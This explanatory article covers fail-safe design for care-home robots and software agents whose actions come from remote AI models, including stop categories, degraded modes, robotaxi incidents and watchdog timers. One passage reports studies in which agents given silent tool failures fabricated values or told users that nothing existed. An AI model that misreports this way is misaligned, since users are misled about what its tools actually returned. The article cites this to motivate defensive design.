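# Fail-safe design and recovery for robots and AI agents when networks, APIs or model outputs fail

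## What can go wrong between a model and a moving machine

Fail-safe design determines what a machine does when part of it, or something it relies on, stops working. A machine is fail-safe if a failure leads to a safe state, a condition it can reach and hold in which the risk to people is acceptable. Train brakes and lifts have worked this way since the nineteenth century. Robots and software agents that act on the output of large AI models are harder to make fail-safe because the component that picks the next action often runs in another building, and its output can be missing, late, garbled, or wrong while looking normal.

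As an invented example, a wheeled robot with one arm fetches cups for the residents of a care home. It drives at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and calls a model in a data centre for its movements. Numbers labelled illustrative are also invented.

### From "bring the cup" to a moving arm

A resident asks the robot to bring the cup, and its onboard software turns the speech into text. The text stays fixed for the whole task, while the camera images keep changing. Ordinary colour cameras deliver 24 to 60 frames a second, according to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a modelling study from the chip maker NVIDIA. The robot's computer combines the latest frames with the instruction and the current positions of the wheels and joints, then sends everything over the building's Wi-Fi and the internet to the data centre.

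A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns images and an instruction into robot movements. *VLALagBench* (2026), a benchmark of how delay affects VLA models, describes a two-part design that many current models use. A vision-language model, of the kind that can answer questions about a photograph, encodes the images and the instruction. A second network, the action expert, then produces the movements. Some designs, such as OpenVLA, instead generate the movement piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text.

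The output is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the model predicts in one call. A chunk typically holds 10 to 50 actions, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026). Chunks let the model run far less often than the arm moves. π0, a widely used VLA model, needs at most 100 ms to compute a chunk, and the robot calls it once every 500 ms. Robots often discard the end of a chunk. In an example from *VLALagBench*, each chunk holds ten actions, the robot carries out the first five, and the next chunk replaces the rest. Jiang and colleagues note that using more of each chunk gives smoother motion and fewer calls, but makes the robot slower to react to changes in the room.

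The care-home robot receives chunks of 50 commands spaced 20 ms apart and switches to a new chunk after 25 (illustrative figures). At each switch, it still has half a second of unused commands, which it can follow if the next chunk arrives slightly late. This reserve is also a hazard, because at full speed the robot would travel 75 cm along the corridor in that time, following a plan based on an increasingly outdated picture.

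On the robot, an action buffer stores the chunk and releases one command at a time. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes such a system, in which a separate thread sends commands at a steady rate so that the arm doesn't have to wait for the network. The motor controller receives each command, measures how far each motor has turned, and adjusts the current until the motor matches the command.

The safety controller is a small, separate computer that runs alongside this chain and has its own sensors. It brakes the robot when the robot's speed or its distance to the nearest obstacle crosses a fixed limit, without identifying anything as a cup or a resident.

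| Layer | Where it runs | Job | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Robot | Capture images | 24–60 (Jiang and colleagues) |
| VLA model | Data centre | Turns images and instruction into a chunk | 2 for π0 (Adamopoulos and colleagues) |
| Action buffer | Robot | Releases single commands | 50 (illustrative) |
| Motor controller | Robot | Makes each motor follow its command | 1,000 (illustrative) |
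| Safety controller | Robot, separate hardware | Brakes when speed or distance crosses a limit | 100 (illustrative) |

On these figures, the motor controller runs 500 times for every call to the model. The controller follows commands precisely even when they are bad.

### Why the model often runs off the robot

Fast graphics processors (GPUs) are heavy and expensive, run hot and use a lot of power, so they are hard to put on a robot. Adamopoulos and colleagues compared a Jetson AGX Thor, a processor made for robots, with server GPUs that the robot reached over Wi-Fi. Even with the network included, the servers cut the delay by up to a factor of about three. They also cite earlier work in which running the model on board shortened battery life by up to 45%. However, their servers are in the same factory as the robots, and a distant data centre would work less well.

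Jiang and colleagues estimate that π0 takes about 53 ms per chunk on the Thor and about 3 ms on a B100, a data-centre GPU, before any network delay. A wired link to a nearby cloud brings the B100's total to about 23 ms. A 4G mobile connection to a faraway cloud brings it to 273 ms, about five times as long as running the model on the robot. These figures are calculated best cases; in the one real implementation they were checked against, the hardware reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. A hypothetical version of π0 thirty times larger would not run on the Thor at all, but would still manage nearly ten calls a second on the B100.

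Some systems split the work between the cloud and the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a Google system whose large backbone runs in the cloud and returns its output in under 160 ms, while a small decoder on the robot turns that output into movements. The full process takes about 250 ms from camera image to a "chunk" of actions. Because each chunk holds several actions, the robot still receives commands at an effective 50 per second.

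The case for running models in a data centre has weakened. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a benchmark of VLA models on robot-sized hardware, describes on-board operation as increasingly feasible. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, ran a compressed model on a robot processor with only 8 GB of memory, and it completed all 200 of its simulated tasks. Nishio (2026), in *VLA Handover*, keeps a small model on the robot and calls a large one on a server only when the small one seems likely to fail. In simulation, this raised the success rate by 11 to 22 percentage points over the small model alone and made 49 to 77% fewer requests than server-only control, though its success rate was still 2 to 4 points lower than with server-only control.

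Remote operation exposes the robot's controller to delay, jitter (delay that varies from message to message) and lost messages, as *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out. Moving the model on board removes these network problems, but the model can still output a wrong chunk of actions.

### Four failures, sorted by what reaches the robot

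*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of the error. For example, if a car's fuel gauge jams at half full, the jammed needle is the fault. It stays dormant while the tank is half full, then produces an error, a false reading, once the level drops. The failure occurs when the car runs out of fuel on the motorway and the engine stops.

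In the same scheme, the failure of one component is a fault for the larger system that contains or uses it. When the data centre stops responding, its failure is a fault for the robot. Whether the robot then fails too depends on how it was designed.

Those designers can usefully sort the data centre's failures by what arrives at the robot. In the simplest case, nothing arrives. For example, the robot rolls into a lift, loses Wi-Fi and receives no new chunk. It has no message to inspect, so it can detect the problem only by timing how long it has waited.

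A chunk can also arrive late. Every number in it may have been right for the picture the model received, but a corridor that was empty in that picture may be occupied two seconds later. The delay varies a good deal between set-ups. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a real robot arm from four different computing back ends, the slowest round trip took 33 times as long as the fastest.

Malformed output is easier to deal with because the program that unpacks the message can reject it immediately. For example, a chunk might have six joint values for an arm with seven joints, break off halfway, or contain text such as an apology instead of numbers.

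The last case is output that is well formed but wrong. A chunk can arrive on time with the right number of values, all within the arm's range, and still send the gripper through the space where a resident's hand is resting.

A well-formed but wrong chunk is the hardest of the four failures to notice. A short program that knows nothing about kitchens can catch the other three, because it can detect silence and lateness with a clock and malformed output by checking the message itself. A well-formed wrong chunk passes the same tests as a good one, so catching it takes a second source of information about the room.

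*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that drives at 1.2 m/s, reacts in 0.25 s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m. It covers 0.30 m before the brakes act and 0.45 m while they do, so with the margin it needs 0.95 m of clear floor. A pallet blocks the sensors' view, and only 0.8 m is reliably clear, but the map is out of date and shows open space. A check on the instruction "move to the target pallet" finds nothing wrong, and a motor controller that uses the same map accepts the speed command, so no component reports a problem. The review uses the example to argue for an extra layer of checks between model and motors. Some caution about that remedy is fair because Or wrote the review as chief executive of a company, STATE16, but the arithmetic holds.

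### The same failure in a software agent

A software agent meets the same problem when it calls an outside service through an API, the interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. Suppose an agent looks up a resident's drink restrictions before it dispatches the robot. The database does not recognise the code in the query, but instead of reporting an error, it returns an empty list marked as a success. The agent takes this to mean that there are no restrictions, and the robot carries ordinary tea to someone who can safely swallow only thickened drinks.

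Commercial services do behave this way. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent a people-search service a query for staff with the seniority "vp" and got 28,417 results. The same query with "vice_president" returned zero results and the same success code, because the service uses only the short form. They then gave tasks on such services to agents built on twelve language models. The agents noticed 12% of the silent failures and repaired none. In 41% of these failures, they told the user that nothing existed. Most of the researchers work for Monid, whose service carried the calls, which limits which services they could test.

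A language model is less likely to invent a tool's output when the tool clearly reports that it failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool's response carried an error status, the model never answered dishonestly under their main prompt, which told it to rely on the tool's output. When the response carried a success status but had a blacked-out value in the answer field, 45.3% of the model's answers were dishonest, meaning that it either asserted a value it did not have or blamed a rule that did not exist. When a success response instead visibly broke off early, 3.5% were dishonest. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now old, and newer models may do better, but the same pattern fits robots, where a downstream component is more likely to use a faulty output if it resembles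 a normal answer.

A limit that does little harm in one layer of a system can lead to a false statement in the next. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls this silent amplification and gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which an agent then reports as "the records".

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and graceful degradation

A lorry's air brakes are an everyday example of fail-safe design. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so when a line bursts, the pressure falls and springs push the brakes on without anyone having to detect the leak first.

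Some machines can't safely stop as soon as something fails. An airliner that loses an engine over the sea has to keep flying, so its designers give it a second engine with a separate fuel feed. Such a system is fail-operational, meaning it keeps performing an essential function after a failure. The care-home robot can usually stop safely, but if the link drops while its arm is holding a cup of hot tea over someone's lap, freezing in place and cutting power to the arm are both poor choices.

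Graceful degradation falls between full service and a stop. The machine gives up speed, range or tasks step by step as parts fail. A car on a temporary spare wheel still gets its passengers home, but at a lower top speed. A robot with a poor connection might drive at half speed and keep its arm folded.

### What the stopping part may depend on

All three designs follow the principle that the part that stops the machine must not depend on the part that may have failed. Avižienis and colleagues describe dependence as a range, from cases where any failure of component B makes component A fail to cases where B cannot make A fail at all. Where B is not dependable enough, they suggest improving B, reducing A's dependence on it, or adding a way to tolerate its failures. A care home cannot improve the internet, so the robot's builders have only the other two options.

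The principle is easy to break by accident. A stop button in a phone app breaks it if the app sends its command through the same data centre. A timer that runs inside the program that talks to the model also breaks it, because a crash of that program stops the timer too. A second model that checks the first gives little protection against a smeared lens if both use the same camera. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats both the working part and its guard.

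The safety controller and the motors on a single robot can't be completely independent, because they share a chassis and probably a battery. If springs close the robot's wheel brakes, as on the lorry, and electric current holds them open, a flat battery stops the wheels.

A safety controller of this kind keeps working through every failure of the data centre, but it protects only against the hazards its limits describe, such as the robot driving into a resident. To catch an error such as bringing the wrong cup, the builders need checks on the content of the model's output, and these can never be as independent or as simple as a brake.

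## Choosing a safe state for each failure

Before writing any code to detect failures, a designer has to choose a safe state for the machine to enter when each one occurs. For each failure, the designer writes down what the machine may be doing, who could get hurt, and which safe state it should enter. The activity matters as much as the failure. A lost link is a nuisance while the care-home robot sits at its charging dock, but could lead to a scald while the robot holds tea over someone's lap. Six failures and four activities (waiting, driving, carrying a hot drink, touching a person) make a grid of 24 cells. Many cells end up with the same entry, but the designer has to fill them all in to find out which.

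### Starting from the parts that can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the older of two common ways to fill the grid. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949, and car and aircraft makers still use versions of it. The analyst lists every part, every way it can fail, and how each failure affects the next part, the whole machine and the people nearby.

For example, when the robot's Wi-Fi link stops carrying data, the action buffer then runs empty. The effect on people depends on what the robot is doing, so the analyst splits the entry by activity. In a lift doorway, the robot blocks the way out, and at a bedside, its arm stays wherever it was.

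In the classic form, the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. For illustration, silence in the corridor might score 3 × 8 × 2 = 48, and a well-formed wrong chunk that pushes the gripper into a hand might score 8 × 3 × 9 = 216, which puts them in a sensible order. But the scores are only ranks, so multiplying them can mislead. A failure that could kill someone, but is rare and fairly easy to detect, might score 10 × 1 × 4 = 40, below the silence in the corridor. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the product with a lookup table that puts severity first. For choosing safe states, the list of failures and their effects is more useful than the scores.

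### Starting from the harm

FMEA handles broken parts well but is weaker on accidents where every part works as designed and the combination is dangerous. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for such cases. The analyst starts with the harm to avoid, such as a scalded resident, and draws a diagram showing which component commands which. The analyst then considers four ways each command could lead to that harm.

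Applied to the command "stop the arm", the method gives these results:

- The command is missing, and the gripper continues into a resident's hand.
- The command comes at a bad moment, and the arm freezes with hot tea above a lap.
- The command comes too late, after the cup has tipped.
- The stop ends too soon, and the arm restarts while the resident is still leaning across it.

The last step is to work out what could cause each case, such as an error in the controller's estimate of the resident's location.

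STPA therefore treats the stop command itself as a possible danger. An FMEA can miss this, since a stop that works perfectly isn't a failure of any part. STPA produces a set of rules, such as "the arm must not stay above a person while it holds hot liquid". However, it yields no probabilities, and an analyst who leaves a component out of the diagram won't find the dangers that component creates. The two methods overlap a good deal, but a team with time for both will find dangers with each that it missed with the other.

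### Three ways to stop

"Stop" is ambiguous for a machine with motors. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | When it suits the care-home robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | A fault makes the motors themselves untrustworthy |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then their power goes off | Driving, with clear floor ahead |
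| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and stay powered | Holding a hot cup |

Under the standard, an emergency-stop button may trigger a category 0 or 1 stop, but not a category 2 stop, because category 2 leaves the machine powered and able to move.

**Driving.** Suppose the robot has spring brakes like those on the lorry described earlier, which slow it at 3 m/s² when the power goes off (all figures in this example are illustrative). A machine decelerating at *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 1.5 m/s, a category 0 stop takes 38 cm and half a second. A gentler category 1 stop at 1 m/s² takes 1.13 m and a second and a half. These figures exclude the time before braking starts.

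The gentle stop is less likely to spill the tea. During steady braking, the tea's surface tilts until its slope equals *a*/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². In a cup 8 cm across, hard braking raises the tea by 1.2 cm at the front rim and gentle braking by 0.4 cm, and sloshing can roughly double both. Hard braking can also tip the robot over. It starts to tip when *a* exceeds *g* × *x*/*h*, where *h* is the height of its centre of gravity and *x* is the horizontal distance from there to the front wheels. With the arm folded, *x* might be 25 cm and *h* 60 cm, giving a limit of 4.1 m/s². With the arm outstretched, they might be 15 cm and 80 cm, which lowers the limit to 1.8 m/s². The spring brakes would then make the robot fall forward, possibly onto the person it was braking to avoid.

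The robot should drive with its arm folded and make a category 1 stop when the floor ahead is clear. The safety controller should use the hard stop only when a person appears within about a metre.

When a robot is holding a hot cup over a resident, a category 0 stop is a poor choice. Without joint brakes the arm falls, and even with them it drops slightly and jerks before they grip. A category 2 stop keeps the cup level, but it is only a temporary measure because the tea is still above the resident. It is better for the robot to move the cup back over its own tray, put it down, and only then cut the power. A gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop the cup in a power failure, but one that stays closed without power will also fail to release a trapped finger.

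**Touching a person.** If the gripper has pressed a resident's hand against a table, a category 0 stop locks the arm with the hand still under it. An ordinary category 2 stop may be worse, because a motor controller holding its position pushes back when someone tries to move the arm. The designer needs a variant in which the motors support the arm's weight but yield to a light push. Staff must also be able to release the brakes by hand, because a frail resident may be too weak for even a light push.

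### When stopping is the hazard

Makers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the vehicle can achieve with whatever still works, which can be high. A car stopped on the hard shoulder and a car stopped in the middle lane of a fast road may both meet the definition.

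The second kind occurred in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped across the city. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. The cars froze instead of pulling over, according to The Next Web (2026). Local media, cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, reported waits of nearly two hours. In an account carried in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, one man said his car eventually drove itself to the side of the road, but he stayed inside because he didn't know where he could walk to. Police reported no injuries.

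The cause is still not officially settled. Police gave a "system malfunction" as their preliminary finding, and customer service told passengers that the network was to blame. In July an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributed the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and their cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped each car where it was. The article also mentions several rear-end collisions, but it names no source for either claim. Wuhan's transport authority promised in April to publish its findings, but on 5 September Apollo Go had still not disclosed the specific cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

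If the July account is right, the cars stopped because their designers had chosen that response to a lost link, and the choice was the problem. A drone maker can't make this mistake, because a drone that loses its link has to fly somewhere or land. Stopping looks like the obvious default for a car, and it may well be acceptable for one car on a quiet street, but a cloud failure affects every car at once, including those on the ring road. An analysis of one vehicle at a time would miss this. Similarly, in a care home with ten robots, one network fault could stop all ten in the corridors that residents need during a fire.

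The stoppage had consequences even though no injuries were reported. China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Straits Times). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that the authorisations were not in force again until July. Apollo Go returned to some outlying parts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car that loses its connection or its remote helpers to handle the situation with its own systems.

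A stopped machine also has to be able to stay stopped safely. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that after San Francisco's fireworks on the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, Waymo robotaxis sat in gridlock for so long that some "apparently" ran out of charge in the middle of the road. Clearing them took several hours. Trock relied on news reports and social media posts, so the cause is less certain than the blockage. The risk is easy to overlook because a waiting car looks idle while its computers, sensors and air conditioning use power.

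A category 2 stop has the same weakness. If the care-home robot draws 80 W while it holds up a cup and has 40 Wh left in its battery (illustrative figures), it can hold the cup for half an hour. It must put the cup down while it still has enough charge to do so. Once it is parked with its spring brakes on, it can wait without power for as long as necessary.

### When moving to a better place is the hazard

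Despite what happened in Wuhan, a vehicle should not always pull over. The strongest evidence is a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car then hit her too. In a filing with the state's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the second impact either.

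The car's response to the impact did further harm. The car struck the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) while braking, and first came to a stop about 1.8 seconds later. The software's possible responses to a collision included an emergency stop and a less drastic one, in which the car moved to the outermost lane and stopped there. The choice depended partly on where the impact had occurred. Just before contact, the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car, recorded a side impact and selected the less drastic response.

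The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then drove on for about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), with the woman underneath. Even a pull-over should not have moved the car, because it was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was wrong on its map. The monitoring software triggered an immediate stop after the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others, which it classed as a degraded state. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it had first touched her. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

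Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so an FMEA that listed only broken parts would have missed it. STPA would class it as a command given at the wrong time, because the car was told to pull over while a person was under it. After contact with anything that could be a person, the car should therefore stay where it is until someone has looked. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

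Pulling over is safe only if the vehicle correctly estimates where people are, and that estimate is least reliable after a collision. Staying put doesn't depend on it. The Wuhan cars had hit nobody when they stopped, and if the network link was all that failed, their own sensors were still working. A short drive to the roadside would then probably have been the better choice.

### Machines that fall over without power

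A wheeled robot is stable with its brakes on, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. If a humanoid 1.7 m tall toppled rigidly, its head would hit the floor at √(3*gL*), where *L* is its height, or about 7 m/s. If it weighed 60 kg, the fall would release about 500 joules. These figures are illustrative, since a robot whose joints went limp would crumple instead. Four-legged robots are lower and hold more of their weight close to the ground, but many of them also collapse when they lose power.

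The safe state for a robot that balances on legs is sitting, kneeling or lying down, and the robot needs power for a second or two to get there. A category 1 stop therefore suits it, with a small reserve battery in case the main one fails. If the fault is in the balance controller itself, these measures don't help, and the remaining protection is to keep people further away than the robot can fall.

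No published standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the problem. According to an ISO proposal, the standards for industrial robots don't deal with the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 ISO had opened a consultation on a committee draft. A wider enquiry and an approval stage remain before publication. The standard covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a humanoid in a care home would fall outside it. ISO refers makers of non-industrial robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

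### A ladder of degraded modes

A designer can implement graceful degradation by arranging the fallback modes in order. Cruise defined five degraded states for faults inside the car, ranked by how much driving ability the car had left. In the mildest, the car kept working until the end of its shift. In the second, it finished its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, a backup system slowed it gradually while steering it out of places such as intersections. In the fifth, the main driving system was gone and the car stopped quickly in its lane.

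The ranking is sensible, but it covers only the car's condition. In San Francisco, the car was not in any degraded state when it hit the woman who ended up under it. A ranking for the care-home robot needs conditions about people as well as parts. The times and speeds below are illustrative.

| Step | Condition for using it | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down to 0.5 m/s, arm folded | Chunks arrive late, but they arrive | Link, model and all onboard parts |
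| Finish the current motion | No new chunk; at most 0.5 s of commands left; clear space ahead | Action buffer, motors, safety controller |
| Retreat to a better place | Stopping here would endanger someone; the way back is clear; no unexpected contact with a person | Onboard sensors, motors, a stored movement |
| Stop, with power on | The way back is blocked, the retreat has taken over 10 s, or the robot has touched someone unexpectedly | Motors, joint sensors, battery |
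| Cut power | The robot is at rest and stable without power, or its motors or joint sensors are faulty | Spring brakes |

The robot uses the highest step whose condition holds. It can skip steps on the way down, so a joint sensor fault in mid-movement takes it straight to the bottom one. Because the robot moves more slowly on the first step, the half-second of commands left in the buffer carries it 25 cm instead of 75 cm if the link then fails completely.

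"Retreat" should mean a movement that the designers have stored and tested and that doesn't depend on the remote model, such as lifting the gripper, drawing it back over the tray and lowering it. The time limit is there because a robot still retreating after ten seconds has probably encountered something its designers didn't foresee.

### One simple stop or several fallbacks

An engineer could reasonably object to the whole ladder. A robot that stops immediately after every failure needs a brake and a trigger, and testers can try that stop in all 24 cells of the grid. With five steps, the next failure can occur on any of them, so testers face 120 combinations, plus ten possible moves from a higher step to a lower one, each of which could go wrong. Every step above the last also relies on sensors and software that the original fault may have damaged. The Cruise collision fits this objection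 closely. The car had several possible responses and chose the wrong one because of one wrong estimate, whereas a car with only an emergency stop would have stayed where it was.

Simple fail-safe behavior also helps the people around the robot. Care staff can learn in a minute that the robot stands still when something fails. A robot that sometimes slows down, sometimes backs away and sometimes waits with its arm in the air is harder to predict, and a nurse who steps in to help may end up in its way.

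The argument for richer fallbacks is that a simple stop shifts some of the danger to other people, which a brake test won't reveal. In Wuhan, the stop may have worked in every car, but passengers were left in fast traffic, and other drivers had to avoid the stopped cars. A legged robot has no simple stop, and when a robot is holding hot tea above a resident's lap, stopping immediately endangers the resident.

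Two accidents can't show how often each design does harm, and nobody has published rates that would. They do suggest that an immediate stop is the right default wherever the machine is stable, slow and out of other people's way, which for the care-home robot covers most of the day. The designer should rank a fallback above stopping only if they can name the person whom stopping would endanger, and if the robot can check the conditions for the fallback with parts that the failure hasn't affected. The retreat with the hot cup passes this test, but tidying away the rest of the cups before stopping does not. The designer should also prevent the robot from starting any new movement, including the retreat, after unexpected contact with a person.

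### Six failures for the care-home robot

The table fills in one cell of the grid for each of six failures, using an activity in which that failure is dangerous.

| Failure | What the robot is doing | Who could get hurt | Safe state | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link goes silent | Holding hot tea over a resident's lap | The resident, by scalding | Cup on the tray, arm folded, power off | Stored retreat, then category 1; if the way back is blocked, category 2 and a call to staff |
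| A chunk arrives late | Driving along a corridor at 1.5 m/s | Anyone who has stepped out since the camera image | Standing by the wall, brakes on | Discard the chunk and slow to 0.5 m/s; if the next is late too, pull in to the wall and make a category 1 stop |
| A chunk is malformed | Reaching for an empty cup on a table | A resident reaching for the same cup | Arm still and clear of the table | Reject the chunk, finish up to 0.5 s of the current motion if the space is clear, then retreat and make a category 1 stop |
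| A chunk is well formed but wrong | Pressing the gripper onto a resident's hand | The resident, by crushed or trapped fingers | Arm still, giving way to a light push | Category 2 with low force, a call to staff, and no new movement until they arrive |
| A joint sensor fails | Moving the arm over a table | Anyone within reach of the arm | Arm locked, power off | Category 0; staff can release the brakes by hand |
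| The battery runs low | Waiting at a blocked door with a cup of tea | Residents who need to get past, or who are close to the cup | Cup on the tray, robot parked by the wall, brakes on | Put the cup down and park while enough charge remains, then category 1 |

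## Detecting a lost connection in time

The care-home robot can start its retreat with the hot cup only once it detects that the link is silent. If the timeout is too long, the robot travels further on old commands, and if it is too short, the robot keeps stopping in the corridor while the link is fine.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A heartbeat is a message that a computer sends at a fixed interval only to show that it and the link are working. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a set response unless a valid message resets it in time. On the robot they work together like this (illustrative figures):

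1. The server in the data centre sends a heartbeat every 100 ms.
2. The robot's safety controller checks each heartbeat and, if it is valid, resets a timer to 300 ms.
3. The timer counts down between heartbeats. In normal service it gets to about 200 ms before the next one resets it.
4. When the link fails, the timer reaches zero 300 ms after the last valid heartbeat.
5. The robot starts the response that its designers chose for the current activity, such as braking in a corridor.

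The watchdog stops the robot when messages no longer arrive, just as a lorry's brakes engage when air pressure falls. This works only if the watchdog and everything it triggers are on the robot. A watchdog in the data centre could detect the lost connection, but its stop command would have to cross the broken link. Running the watchdog on the separate safety controller also protects it from crashes in the program that communicates with the model.

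### Heartbeats that hide a failure

If a separate program on the server sends the heartbeats, they keep coming while the model is frozen. The model produces only two chunks a second, so the server can't tie every heartbeat to a new chunk, but it can stop sending heartbeats when the latest chunk is more than 0.7 s old (illustrative). PX4, open-source autopilot software for drones, uses a more direct method when another computer steers the drone. That computer must send at least two messages a second, according to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, and with the drone protocol MAVLink the same message carries both the command and the sign of life.

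A link can also fail in only one direction. The robot's camera images might stop reaching the data centre while heartbeats still reach the robot. *Plane Failsafe Function*, from ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot project, describes an option that makes the aircraft also react when its radio reports that the ground station is no longer receiving its status updates. The care-home robot can get similar protection by sending numbered requests and accepting only heartbeats that answer them.

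Equipment between the sender and the watchdog can keep outputting plausible values after the connection is lost. Some radio receivers for model aircraft output preset control positions when they lose the signal, and in one configuration the autopilot can't detect the loss. ArduPilot describes how this could cause a crash. In its example, an aircraft low on battery drifts out of radio range while trying to land, and the receiver's preset values select a different flight mode, which cancels the landing. ArduPilot recommends receivers that output nothing after losing the signal.

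Designers also have to decide what the watchdog does before the first heartbeat. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, the response to a lost ground station on underwater vehicles stays inactive until a station has connected. PX4 requires at least a second of messages before it lets the external computer steer. The care-home robot should follow PX4 and keep its brakes on until heartbeats have arrived steadily for a while.

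### An expiry time on every command

Motors can be following an old command even when the link is working. A motor controller that receives "drive at 1.5 m/s" normally holds that speed until another command replaces it. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* advises a short timeout for manual control because a drone likewise keeps flying on the last known stick position until the timeout triggers.

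If each command has an expiry time, the robot can ignore expired commands and stop when it has no valid one left. Without expiry times, the robot would keep driving at its last speed if the part of the server that sends commands crashed while the heartbeats continued. It would also obey a command that the network delivered four seconds late, and set off down a corridor that may no longer be clear. In a chunk, each movement needs its own expiry time, because the fiftieth is due almost a second after the first.

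Many wheeled robots already have a version of this. ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, has a standard controller for robots that steer by turning their left and right wheels at different speeds. According to ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller*, the controller takes time-stamped velocity commands and, by default, stops the robot automatically when the latest command is more than 0.5 s old. It does this by replacing the old command with zero speed, as a ROS change log describes. At 1.5 m/s, the care-home robot would travel 75 cm in that half-second before it began to brake. A robot vacuum cleaner at 0.3 m/s would travel 15 cm, so the default suits some machines much better than others.

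The time stamp matters because a late command looks new if the robot measures its age only from arrival. In controller versions that have an option for this, ros2_control calculates the command's age from the stamp by default. But this works only if the sender's and robot's clocks agree. If the sending computer's clock runs two seconds ahead of the robot's, a command that should last 0.5 s stays valid for 2.5 s. If it runs two seconds behind, the robot rejects every command. The first error is more dangerous because the robot appears to work normally.

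Commands from software agents need expiry times too. If an agent sends a command to unlock the medicine cupboard for a nurse, and the command arrives ten minutes later, the lock should reject it.

### Timing settings in ROS 2

ROS 2 programs publish messages on named topics, and other programs subscribe to those topics. In *ROS QoS*, Burek (2019) argued for adding three timing settings to the framework. ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* describes how they work now.

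| Setting | What the developer chooses | What happens past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The longest expected gap between messages | The subscriber gets a "deadline missed" event |
| Lifespan | The longest time from publishing to reception | ROS 2 drops the message without telling anyone |
| Liveliness | How a publisher shows that it is working, and how long each sign counts (the lease duration) | The subscriber gets a "liveliness changed" event |

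The robot's chunks should arrive every 500 ms, so the developers might choose, for example, a deadline of 600 ms and a lifespan of 300 ms. They need both because, with a lifespan alone, a slow network could make every chunk expire on the way, and the robot would receive neither chunks nor a warning.

None of this protection is on by default, because durations left unset are usually infinite. The events also don't stop the robot unless the developer writes code that responds to them. In the automatic liveliness mode, any message from a program counts as a sign of life for everything the program publishes, so a stream of battery readings would hide that the motion commands had stopped. In the manual mode, the publisher of the commands has to give its own sign of life.

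Mismatched deadline settings can also stop ROS 2 from connecting the robot to the server. For example, if the robot requests a 600 ms deadline and the server offers none, no commands get through. This is safe if the robot's brakes are still on, but it may be confusing to debug.

By default, ROS 2 also resends lost messages. That suits a map or a log file, but a resent heartbeat arrives late and shows only that the link worked a moment ago. ROS 2's sensor data profile accepts some losses in exchange for timely delivery, which also makes sense for heartbeats. These settings all depend on software on the robot's main computer, so they can give an early warning but can't replace the watchdog on the safety controller.
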